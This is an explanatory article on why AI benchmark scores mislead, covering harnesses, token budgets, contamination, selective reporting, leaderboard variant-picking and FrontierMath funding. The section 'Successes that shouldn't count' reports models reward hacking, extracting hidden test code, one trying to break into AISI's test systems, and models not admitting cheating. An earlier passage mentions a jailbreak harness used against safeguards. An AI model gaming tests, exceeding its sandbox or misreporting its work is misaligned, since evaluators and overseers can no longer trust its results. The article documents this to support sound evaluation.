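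Harness improvements can also make old and new scores on the same benchmark incomparable. The research group Epoch AI made a major upgrade to its harness, test environments and token limits for a popular coding test on February 12, 2026, according to its page *SWE-bench Verified*. When Epoch retested key models, their scores rose significantly. Its main graph now leaves out results from before the upgrade.

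The right harness depends on the claim, and OpenAI distinguishes three cases.

| Claim | Suitable harness |
|---|---|
| A system can do a kind of task | The strongest credible setup, with the tools and budget that a capable user would have |
| System A does better than system B | The same tasks, scoring and budget for both, in one shared harness or a few standard ones chosen beforehand |
| A system's safeguards withstand attack | Whatever setup gives the assumed attacker the strongest credible attack |

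In launch tables, a developer often runs its own model in its own harness and copies the rival's score from the rival's announcement. OpenAI advises labeling such a result as a comparison of systems. A customer choosing between the two systems may want exactly that comparison, but a two-point lead for one system doesn't show that its model is better.

A shared harness may suit one company's models more than another's. OpenAI suggests its own product, Codex CLI, as a possible shared harness for coding agents. Being open to inspection doesn't make its code neutral. Epoch tries to be fairer by giving every model both an editing tool in Anthropic's style and one in OpenAI's. Testers can also check their setup against a known result. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety describes reproducing OpenAI's reported scores for GPT-5.4 in Codex before relying on its own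 test software.

In tests of safeguards, a better harness lowers the score because it helps the attacker. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-5.5, its experts used Codex to build a harness that kept a successful jailbreak (a prompt pattern that gets past the safeguards) in place from turn to turn. According to OpenAI, this attack worked on all the malicious cybersecurity requests OpenAI had supplied. A test limited to simple prompts could have made the safeguards look much stronger.

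### The budget

Models generally do better when they can use more tokens. OpenAI's guidance cites an AISI test on a cyber range, a simulated network for a model to attack, in which raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also gives the 100 million figure and adds that performance would probably keep improving with larger budgets, especially for recent models.

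OpenAI doesn't specify whether "up to 59%" means percentage points or a relative gain. AISI reports progress on one range as the average number of steps completed out of 32, so the figure most likely means that some model completed up to 59% more steps. For example, a model that had completed 10 steps would then complete about 16. "Up to" also means that this was the largest improvement, not the typical one.

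AISI found a similar effect on shorter tasks. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes AISI's experiments with Irregular, a company that also tests AI models' hacking skills. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rates increased roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points.

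AISI gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points on average. At that rate, a developer could gain two points by allowing about 29% more tokens. A two-point lead on such a test therefore means little unless both models had the same token budget.

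This relationship between budget and score won't hold everywhere. AISI notes that METR's results suggest it may fail for some software engineering tasks, and Fable 5.2 scored lower on FrontierCode at its highest effort setting than at the one below. Testers can check whether it holds by plotting scores against budgets. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, OpenAI advises reporting the score as a lower bound on the model's ability.

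A small token budget can be the right choice for a comparison. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it tracks progress over time, and acknowledges that this understates their ability. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate the measure it uses for tracking. The resulting figures would be a poor basis for estimating how much damage a well-funded attacker could do.

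Irregular proposes reporting cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If each attempt costs \$10, about AISI's average at the 50-million-token limit, and 5% succeed, the cost per success is \$200. That is expensive for fixing a typo but very cheap for breaking into a bank. As the token limit rises, cost per success first falls because more attempts succeed, then rises because models spend the extra tokens on attempts that have already gone wrong.

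### The scoring rule

Berriche and colleagues ran 10 models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks, with 48,662 questions in all. They found 15 kinds of fault in the benchmarks' instructions and software. The table shows how much some choices about generating and marking answers changed the score.

| Change | Model and benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the model write past its first line break | Qwen3.6, RedSage-Bench | 0% | 85.9% |
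| Accept an answer that starts correctly, instead of requiring an exact match | Primus-Merged, RedSage-Bench | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Count unreadable answers as wrong | Gemma-4, CTI-Bench (finding root causes) | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Compare the probabilities of the options, instead of reading a written answer | Gemma-4, RedSage-Bench | 45.7% | 86.6% |
| The same | Qwen3.6, RedSage-Bench | 85.9% | 59.2% |

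Qwen3.6 reasons before it answers, and the original software cut off its output at the first line break, before it reached an answer. Gemma-4 got a perfect score because the software could read only two of its answers to 1,000 questions, both correct, and ignored the other 998. With a marking method that could read its answers, Gemma-4 scored 70.9%. The last two rows show that a scoring rule can help one model and hurt another, so applying the same rule to both doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

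These are extreme cases. Among the eight models whose scores depended on whether the test used probabilities or written answers, the median difference was 2.8 points, which is still enough to create or erase a two-point lead.

To see how much such choices affected rankings, the researchers built a harness that standardized nine settings wherever the benchmark allowed it, keeping the questions and correct answers unchanged. Nine of the 10 models moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. On MMLU-CS, a set of 100 computer security questions, all four models specialized for cybersecurity fell by three to seven places, while Gemma-4 rose by six. If $d_i$ is the number of places that model $i$ moved, and there are $n$ models, the Spearman correlation between the old and new rankings is

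$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

On MMLU-CS, the squared changes in rank add up to 242, which gives a rank correlation of −0.47, so the new ranking was closer to the reverse of the old ranking than to the old ranking itself. The correlation was 0.03 on SecEval and between 0.42 and 0.73 on the other six benchmarks.

GPT-5.4 was the exception and never moved more than one place. It didn't move at all on SecEval, so the ranking there presumably starts from the repaired run and not from 0.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is also a strong commercial model, but it rose five places on MMLU-CS and fell five on SecEval. The larger moves are unlikely to be due to chance. When the researchers resampled the questions 5,000 times, every move of three or more places kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the samples.

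The standardized rankings also depend on the researchers' choices, such as whether to give partial credit and whether to use a language model to read and mark the answers. They acknowledge that other choices would be defensible. Their results come only from cybersecurity, though faults such as a token limit that is too low could occur in any field.

Code benchmarks must also choose between running automatic tests and asking people whether they would use the code. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR had four maintainers from three open-source projects review patches from five AI models and from the humans who had originally fixed the bugs. The maintainers would have rejected many patches that passed the tests. The panel was small, but the result supports Cognition's decision to have FrontierCode assess whether a maintainer would accept a patch.

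### Successes that shouldn't count

OpenAI's guidance lists five hazards for testers to look for. Reward hacking (getting credit through an unintended shortcut) and contamination raise a score. Refusals and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) lower it. Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, for example, fell from 93% to 56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures. Broken tasks can raise or lower a score.

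Counting reward hacks as successes can greatly raise METR's time horizon estimates. A 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which a model should succeed half the time. METR fits a curve of success rate against task length and finds where it crosses 50%. OpenAI's guidance reports that GPT-5.4's time horizon was first estimated at about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from reward hacking, and without those successes the estimate was about 6 hours.

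METR runs every task six times, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which added GPT-5.4 on April 10, 2026. Language models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious runs, several human reviewers check them, and METR then recalculates the result. The evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks. A developer that skipped the review could have announced a time horizon for GPT-5.4 twice as long as the corrected one.

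Correcting the score for cheating was harder with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) found that Sol cheated more often than any other public model tested in the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put code into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. Sol's time horizon depends almost entirely on how one treats the runs in which it cheated.

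| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the test's reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting a cheating run as a failure may understate Sol's ability, since it might have solved the task without cheating if it had found no shortcut. Leaving the run out avoids assuming that Sol would have failed, but it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. METR instead used other benchmark scores and the general trend to conclude that Sol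 wasn't far beyond existing models.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested had tried to cheat on the institute's cybersecurity tests. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of its runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. One task was impossible because AISI had set it up wrongly. The model working on it wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test systems. This set off a security alert.

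Asking models whether they cheated isn't a reliable check. They didn't consistently admit it, and they called the behavior wrong less than half the time. AISI therefore reads the transcripts itself before publishing a capability result. It believes no undetected cheating has inflated its published scores, but it can't guarantee this. If a launch table shows a two-point lead and doesn't describe such a review, the lead may only mean that the top model was better at finding shortcuts.

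### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

For about a year and a half, developers routinely included SWE-bench Verified scores in the results tables they published when launching models. Its 500 tasks come from bugs and requests in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and must write a change that passes hidden tests. OpenAI assembled the set in August 2024 from a larger benchmark and had three engineers check each of 1,699 candidate tasks.

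On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's earlier model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 82 of the tasks (59.4%) had serious faults.

Most of the faulty tasks had tests that were too narrow. In one, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that gives the function a different name fails. Other tests were too broad. One task was based on a change that fixed three bugs in a mathematics library. The tests check all three, but the description mentions only one.

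These 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, so the leading models had nearly run out of sound tasks to improve on. The number of faulty tasks may be higher, because OpenAI audited only the tasks that were difficult for o3. Epoch, which had earlier estimated an error rate of only 5 to 10%, now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

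Contamination can help a model pass faulty tasks, which should otherwise hold all models back. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter named `edit_only` that the description didn't call for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that the parameter had appeared in the Django framework around version 4.1. If memorization explains all 31 successes, it added 6.2 points to the model's score. A two-point lead near the top of this table could easily result from one model's training data containing more of the answers.

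OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models about each task, with up to 15 turns to draw out memorized material. All three produced memorized details of at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, reproduced details of the description and the exact change to the code. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment from a fix word for word. This is convincing evidence that the models had been trained on the material, but it doesn't measure how much that training raised their scores.

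Outside researchers had raised the problem earlier. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) reports that models could name the file containing a bug with up to 76% accuracy without seeing the code, and did worse on projects outside the benchmark. The paper distinguishes memory of a particular solution from general familiarity with a popular project. Knowing Django well is a useful ability, but it may not help a customer whose code the model has never seen.

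OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It withdrew the recommendation less than five months later, on July 8, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. An audit described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* had found about 30% of the tasks broken. Some had tests that rejected correct solutions, as in the earlier benchmark. Others had tests that checked too little and passed incomplete solutions, which raises scores.

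Others found similar faults in the benchmark, which matters because people may suspect that a company that abandons a benchmark dislikes its own results. The independent audit in *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* classified 15 to 24% of the tasks as unsolvable. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

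OpenAI's figures support the same conclusion. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's automated review, the more lenient of its two reviews, classed 27.4% of the tasks as broken, leaving 72.6% sound. The best model must therefore have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 7.7% of the benchmark. The automated review found tests that check too little in 4.1% of the tasks, which could explain some of these passes. For the rest, the model must have guessed, remembered or looked up requirements that the task didn't state.

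In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Naman Jain of Cursor, a company that sells AI coding tools, audited runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its Max setting and found that 63% of its successes on SWE-bench Pro came from retrieving the existing fix. Scores fell sharply when the testers removed the change history and restricted internet access. Cursor sells its own model, but these precautions are sensible, and both Epoch and the Center for AI Safety take similar ones. Using new, private tasks also keeps models from relying on remembered answers, at least until the tasks leak.

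### How much of a lead is luck

Even a sound test in a fair harness has sampling error. On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the standard error of a 90% score, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, is 2.1 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval of about plus or minus 4 points.

A two-point lead on this test is a difference of four questions, such as 182 right for model A and 178 for model B. If the models had taken separate tests of 198 questions each, the uncertainty in the difference between their scores would be plus or minus 5.7 points, and a reader could conclude very little from the lead.

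They took the same test, though, and this makes the comparison more precise. Most questions are easy for both models or hard for both, and these don't help to separate them. Only the questions on which they disagree matter. If $a$ is the share of questions that only A gets right and $c$ is the share that only B gets right, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a+c-(a-c)^2}{n}}$$

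Suppose A gets six questions right that B misses, and B gets two right that A misses. The uncertainty shrinks to plus or minus 2.8 points, about half of what it was, but this is still more than A's lead. The evidence for A would be strongest if it got every question right that B did, plus four more. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and four tosses all come out the same way one time in eight. So a four-question lead can't meet the usual 5% standard of evidence on this test, whichever questions each model gets right.

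More questions would make a small lead easier to distinguish from chance. If model A alone is right on 3% of the questions and model B alone on 1%, a paired comparison, which matches their answers question by question, needs about 380 questions to distinguish A's two-point lead statistically from zero. Comparing only the overall scores, such as 92% and 90%, would take about 1,570 questions for each model. Readers can seldom do the paired calculation because launch tables don't show which questions each model got right. Running the same questions again reduces the effect of random variation in a model's answers, but it doesn't make the questions more representative.

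Pairing also weakens a common complaint about METR's time horizons. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that the confidence intervals are too wide to separate GPT-4 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months later and was clearly better. The intervals overlap substantially, but if both models attempted the same tasks, their scores share much of the uncertainty, and the difference between them may be clearer than the overlap suggests. The complaint is stronger for the newest models, because METR has few tasks long enough to test them.

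### Repeated attempts

A score also depends on how many tries the model gets. With $k$ independent tries at a task, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$, where $p$ is the chance of success on each try.

GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones", an AISI cyber range that simulates an attack on a corporate network, in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate is 30%, it has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. The 83% is more relevant to someone defending a network, provided that the attacker can make five attempts and the first four go undetected. But ten attempts are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%, which puts the chance of at least one success in five attempts between 29% and more than 99%.

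The formula for the chance of at least one success in several attempts applies to a single task. Applying it to an average over many tasks can badly overstate the benefit of trying again. METR found that on tasks that take human experts between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, its average success rate is 50%, and the formula predicts that it will solve 97% of all the tasks within five tries. It would actually solve about 66%, because more tries don't help with the tasks it always fails.

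Even so, allowing a second attempt in the same example raises the score from 50% to 58%. If one company reports first attempts and another reports the better of two, the second could report a score eight points higher for the same model.

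## Which results reach the public

A developer can run every test fairly and copy every score correctly but still give readers the wrong impression by choosing which results to publish. Suppose two equally good models are tested on the same 20 benchmarks. By chance, each will score higher on about ten. If each company publishes only the results where its own model won, each launch post will show that company's model ahead on every benchmark listed.

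Launch posts seldom report only the benchmarks a model wins. Anthropic's table for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, for instance, included two rows that neither model won. But developers choose which rival to compare with, which version of their own model to test, and which number to put in the headline. A good headline number can distract readers from results that got worse.

### The choice of benchmark

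*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) lists every benchmark mentioned in the main announcements of 139 releases in 2025, recorded by hand. The releases came from 11 developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Of the 139 releases, 112 mentioned at least one benchmark, and together they mentioned 231 different ones. Of these benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) were each used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) each appeared in only one release. The most common, a high-school mathematics contest called AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, and the tenth most common in 24.5%.

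Someone comparing two new models from their launch posts will therefore often find few tests in common. The percentages somewhat overstate the problem, though. They count each benchmark once, whether it appeared in one post or fifty, but a reader who opens a post at random will see the common benchmarks much more often than the rare ones. The sample also includes models that make images, audio and video, which are tested on benchmarks that don't apply to chatbots. And a developer that is the only one using a benchmark may still publish its rivals' scores on it, although the comparison then depends on one company's choice of test.

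Developers also describe the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench was introduced as a coding benchmark, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as one. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have called it a test of reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

Many of the tests come from industry, which employs 43.9% of benchmark authors, compared with 39.0% in academia. For benchmarks published in 2025, the shares are 49.3% and 33.0%, and for those that Western developers highlighted, industry's share is 64.5%. Developers wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks they used on their own models. This isn't evidence of rigging, since writing hard tests takes money and staff, which these companies have. OpenAI also publicly retired SWE-bench Verified, which it had assembled itself. Still, a company that writes a test knows better than anyone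 what earns a high score on it, and can choose not to publish a test on which its model does badly.

Baack and colleagues add that criticism of a benchmark seems to have little effect on its popularity. In July 2025 the research group FutureHouse reported that published literature contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. More than 60% of the year's mentions of the benchmark came after that report. But the benchmark was new in 2025 and nearly half the year was left, so many of the mentions would probably have come late in the year anyway.

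The researchers acknowledge several limits to the study. It covers a single year, and one person sorted the benchmarks into categories, with the others reviewing. The sorting could affect the findings about labels but not the counts of 63.2% and 38.5%. The study also leaves out system cards, where developers usually report results on bias and resistance to prompt injection. The absence of such tests from the 231 benchmarks therefore shows what developers advertise, not everything they test. The researchers also could not see which tests developers ran but did not report, so the fragmented picture could result from companies hiding bad results or from companies having different products to sell.

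### The choice of rival

When Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus in 2024, it reported a score of 86.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 academic subjects, compared with 86.4% for GPT-4. The GPT-4 figures dated from March 2023, and OpenAI had since improved the model. Anthropic mentioned higher GPT-4 scores in a footnote. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, published in July 2024 by the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan, compared Opus with the newer GPT-4 Turbo, which scored higher on more than half of the benchmarks for which both had results. Chan had used all of these models and still thought Opus was slightly better than any version of GPT-4. Opus was probably the better model, although Anthropic's table did not prove it.

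OpenAI's post for GPT-4o reported a score of 88.7% on MMLU. GPT-4o reasoned step by step to get that score, while the other models in the chart answered without doing so. Tested the same way as the others, GPT-4o scored 87.2%, which cuts its lead over Opus from 1.9 points to 0.4. The caption disclosed the method used for GPT-4o but didn't make clear that the other models were tested differently.

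Rivals' scores can also change after a launch. OpenAI published its table for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and revised it within hours. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, Astra's score stayed at 97.6%, while the score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 43 problems, two of them public, and the percentages all fit a test on the other 41, with each problem worth about 2.4 points. On such a test, Astra would have solved 40 problems and Fable 5.1 first 36, then 32, then 34, so Astra's lead would have gone from four problems to eight, then to six.

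The changes may not have had a bad motive. OpenAI also raised Fable 5.1's score on a health benchmark, from 56.6% to 58.1%, and told Forlini it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimates. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, considers such late changes normal. He wants companies to report what they changed about the test whenever they revise a number.

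OpenAI also chose to report the maximum score at any effort setting, as disclosed in the table's small print. On ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark, it reported 99.99%. The foundation that runs the benchmark got 99.9% with a particularly powerful harness and 63% with its standard one. Even 63% was far above the score of any other public model, so Astra would still have led on this test if OpenAI had reported the lower figure.

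### The best of 27

Chatbot Arena was the best-known ranking of chatbots in early 2025. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model $i$ a strength $\pi_i$ and sets its chance of beating model $j$ at

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j}$$

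*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers tested many unreleased model variants on Chatbot Arena and could publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 variants in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and another 16 on the site's separate ranking for image tasks. Google tested ten, and academic laboratories tested none.

Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even when the variants are equally good. Suppose 27 variants have the same true rating, and each measured rating differs from it by a random error with standard error $\sigma$. A single variant has a 2.3% chance of scoring at least $2\sigma$ too high. The chance that none of the 27 does so is $0.9772^{27}$, or 54%, so nearly half the time the top score is at least that much too high. With $\varphi$ for the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi$ for its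 cumulative probability, the average error of the top score is

$$\sigma\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\cdot 27\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{26}\,dx \approx 2.0\,\sigma$$

In one experiment, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. The 95% intervals were roughly plus or minus 21 points, which implies a standard error $\sigma$ of about 11. The best of 27 such copies would therefore score about 21 points too high on average.

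LMArena, the site's operator, disputed much of this. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the two copies' intervals overlap, so the gap between them was statistical noise. That is correct, but noise still tends to raise the published score when a developer can choose the higher of two.

LMArena's argument that the advantage fades is more persuasive. The site keeps collecting votes after a model's release, and the earlier selection doesn't affect these new votes. The standard error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of votes. In LMArena's own simulation, testing 50 variants gave a gain of about 11 points after 3,000 votes, which would make it about 10 points for 27 variants. If the ratings work like those in chess, a model with a 10-point advantage would beat an equal 51.4% of the time. That is a trivial difference in quality,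 though it may be enough to move a model up a place or two where scores are close. LMArena also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the model's score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in.

Singh and colleagues give two much larger estimates, which don't agree. One passage of their paper gives about 50 points from testing 20 variants, and another gives about 100 points from testing ten. Both come from simulations in which the researchers had to assume how much the variants differ in real quality. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note defending the leaderboard, objects that this mixes up luck with the discovery of a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. The objection about luck is a good one, but it doesn't address the disadvantage to a competitor that entered one model because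 it didn't know it could enter 27. LMArena replies that it had published its policy in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for.

Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and they say their experience submitting those models prompted the study. They never saw the private variants' final scores, so they can't show that Meta published the highest-scoring of its 27 variants.

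Collecting new votes doesn't correct the rating of a model built to please voters. In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Chatbot Arena. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that Meta seems to have entered a version "optimized for conversationality", which differed from the one that users could get. Voters who like a model's style will go on liking it, so the rating will be accurate, but for a version that the public can't use. Meta denied that it had artificially boosted its scores. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026), Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

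Training on the leaderboard's own data can have a similar effect. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a small model three times, drawing 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples from Chatbot Arena. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the site, the model's win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70% Arena data. Its MMLU score fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena objects that a language model judged the ArenaHard answers, so the gain might be smaller with human voters.

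Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every variant's score and to cap the number of private variants, perhaps at three. With three equally good variants, the top score would still be 0.85 standard errors too high on average. Publishing all the scores would be the better remedy because readers could then see the spread.

### FrontierMath and o3

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3, a new reasoning model, had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark Epoch AI had created with expert mathematicians. Most rival models scored around 2%. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, and many of the mathematicians hadn't known this.

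According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to both the problems and the solutions, except that it would receive only the problems for a set of 50, which Epoch was still finalizing at the time of writing. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement and received it shortly before the o3 announcement. In a comment on the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu called the lack of openness a mistake and said that Epoch should have negotiated harder. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI's agreement not to train on the problems was only verbal.

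OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. Epoch then tested it and got a score of about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). Many people suspected that OpenAI had used its access to inflate the first score, but there are several more ordinary explanations.

The o3 model that OpenAI released was different from the December preview it had tested. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) says OpenAI confirmed the difference, and that the preview could use more computing power per question than customers would get. On ARC Prize's benchmark, the preview scored 76%, or 88% with the limits lifted, while the released o3 scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimized the released version for cost and general usefulness, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*.

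The problems differed too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* says that OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. That difference can't account for the whole gap. Ten percent of 290 is 29 problems. Even if the earlier set included all 29 and the ten problems that Epoch has since made public, and the released o3 could solve those ten as well, it would have scored only 39 out of 180, or 22%.

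Epoch also suggests that OpenAI used a stronger harness and a larger budget, and a second discrepancy supports this. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* notes that OpenAI reported 32% for a smaller model, o3-mini, when it prompted the model to use a programming tool, while the model scored 11% in Epoch's harness. Both figures are for high reasoning effort on a model that OpenAI had put on sale, so a special preview version is a less likely explanation here.

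According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, OpenAI's December results included a lower figure that matched what Epoch later found. OpenAI headlined the 25% instead, which was probably an honest score for a model and computing budget that were not available to customers.

The best evidence on whether access to the solutions helped comes from Tier 4, a harder set that Epoch added later. OpenAI could see 28 of the 48 private problems, and Epoch held out the other 20. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, five of them from the held-out set. It therefore solved 25% of the held-out problems and 11% of those OpenAI could see, the opposite of what memorized solutions would produce. The numbers are small and concern a later model, so they can't settle what happened with o3. The deal gave outsiders good reason to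 distrust the score, but nobody has shown that it made the score wrong, so Branford and Kraft go too far when they write that it "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation".

On June 12, 2026, Epoch released a second version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, leaving 338. Scores rose and rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Both the 25% and the 10% for o3 therefore probably understated what the model could do under each set of conditions. Epoch's page for the new version discloses OpenAI's funding and its exclusive access to part of the benchmark.

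Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier, solving all but one of the 41 private problems, so the tier has little room left to measure improvement. At least 13 of those problems should come from the old held-out set, since Epoch removed only seven. Unless OpenAI's access has widened, Astra therefore solved at least 12 problems whose answers OpenAI didn't have. Anthropic, which has no access, reached 83% with Fable 5.1.

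### When outsiders repeat the test

Although critical in that article, Chan thought that specific claims about benchmark results were almost always correct, and Epoch AI found evidence for this in 2025. It took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared its own scores for them on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, with the published ones.

| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Epoch's standard error |
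|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | 2.7 |

For each model, Epoch divided the gap between the reported score and its own by the standard error. A result beyond plus or minus 1.96 would have been statistically significant, and none exceeded 1. Mistral hadn't published a score, so Epoch used one from an outside tester that Mistral endorsed. Six of the seven scores published by the other developers were higher than Epoch's. Across all seven, the developers' scores were an average of 1.1 points higher, but that average is about the size of its standard error, so it may well be chance.

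This is good evidence that developers don't invent their GPQA scores or inflate them by large amounts, but it can't rule out smaller inflation. With these standard errors, a published score had to be about four to six points too high before the test would detect it, and two points are enough to change the order of models in a launch table. GPQA is also easy for outsiders to repeat, so cheating on it is risky. A company might be less careful with an internal benchmark that nobody else can run.

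Agreement between two testers does not settle what a GPQA score means, because a model that had memorized some of the questions would do equally well for both.

A company can report its score on one benchmark accurately and still choose which version of its model to use on another. The table shows that Llama 4 Maverick's published GPQA score was within three points of Epoch's, yet Meta had used a special version of the model on Chatbot Arena. Epoch tested one model per developer on one benchmark, so its result doesn't show how companies choose which benchmarks to report, which rivals to compare against or which results to headline.

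### How often models guess

Accuracy, the usual headline number, doesn't show what a model does when it doesn't know the answer, which many users would like to know. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that tests which reward right answers without penalizing wrong ones encourage models, and the companies that train them, to attempt every question. Suppose one model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly and 40 wrongly, while another answers 55 correctly and 5 wrongly, and says it doesn't know the other 40. The first has higher accuracy, but most people would rather ask the second about their medication because it gives fewer wrong answers.

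The firm's AA-Omniscience test reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it guessed instead of declining:

$$\text{guessing rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers}+\text{questions declined}}$$

In the first example the rate is 100%, and in the second it is 11%. The table gives the firm's results from fall 2026.

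| Model | Effort | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Max | 92% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Max | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Max | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Max | 50% |
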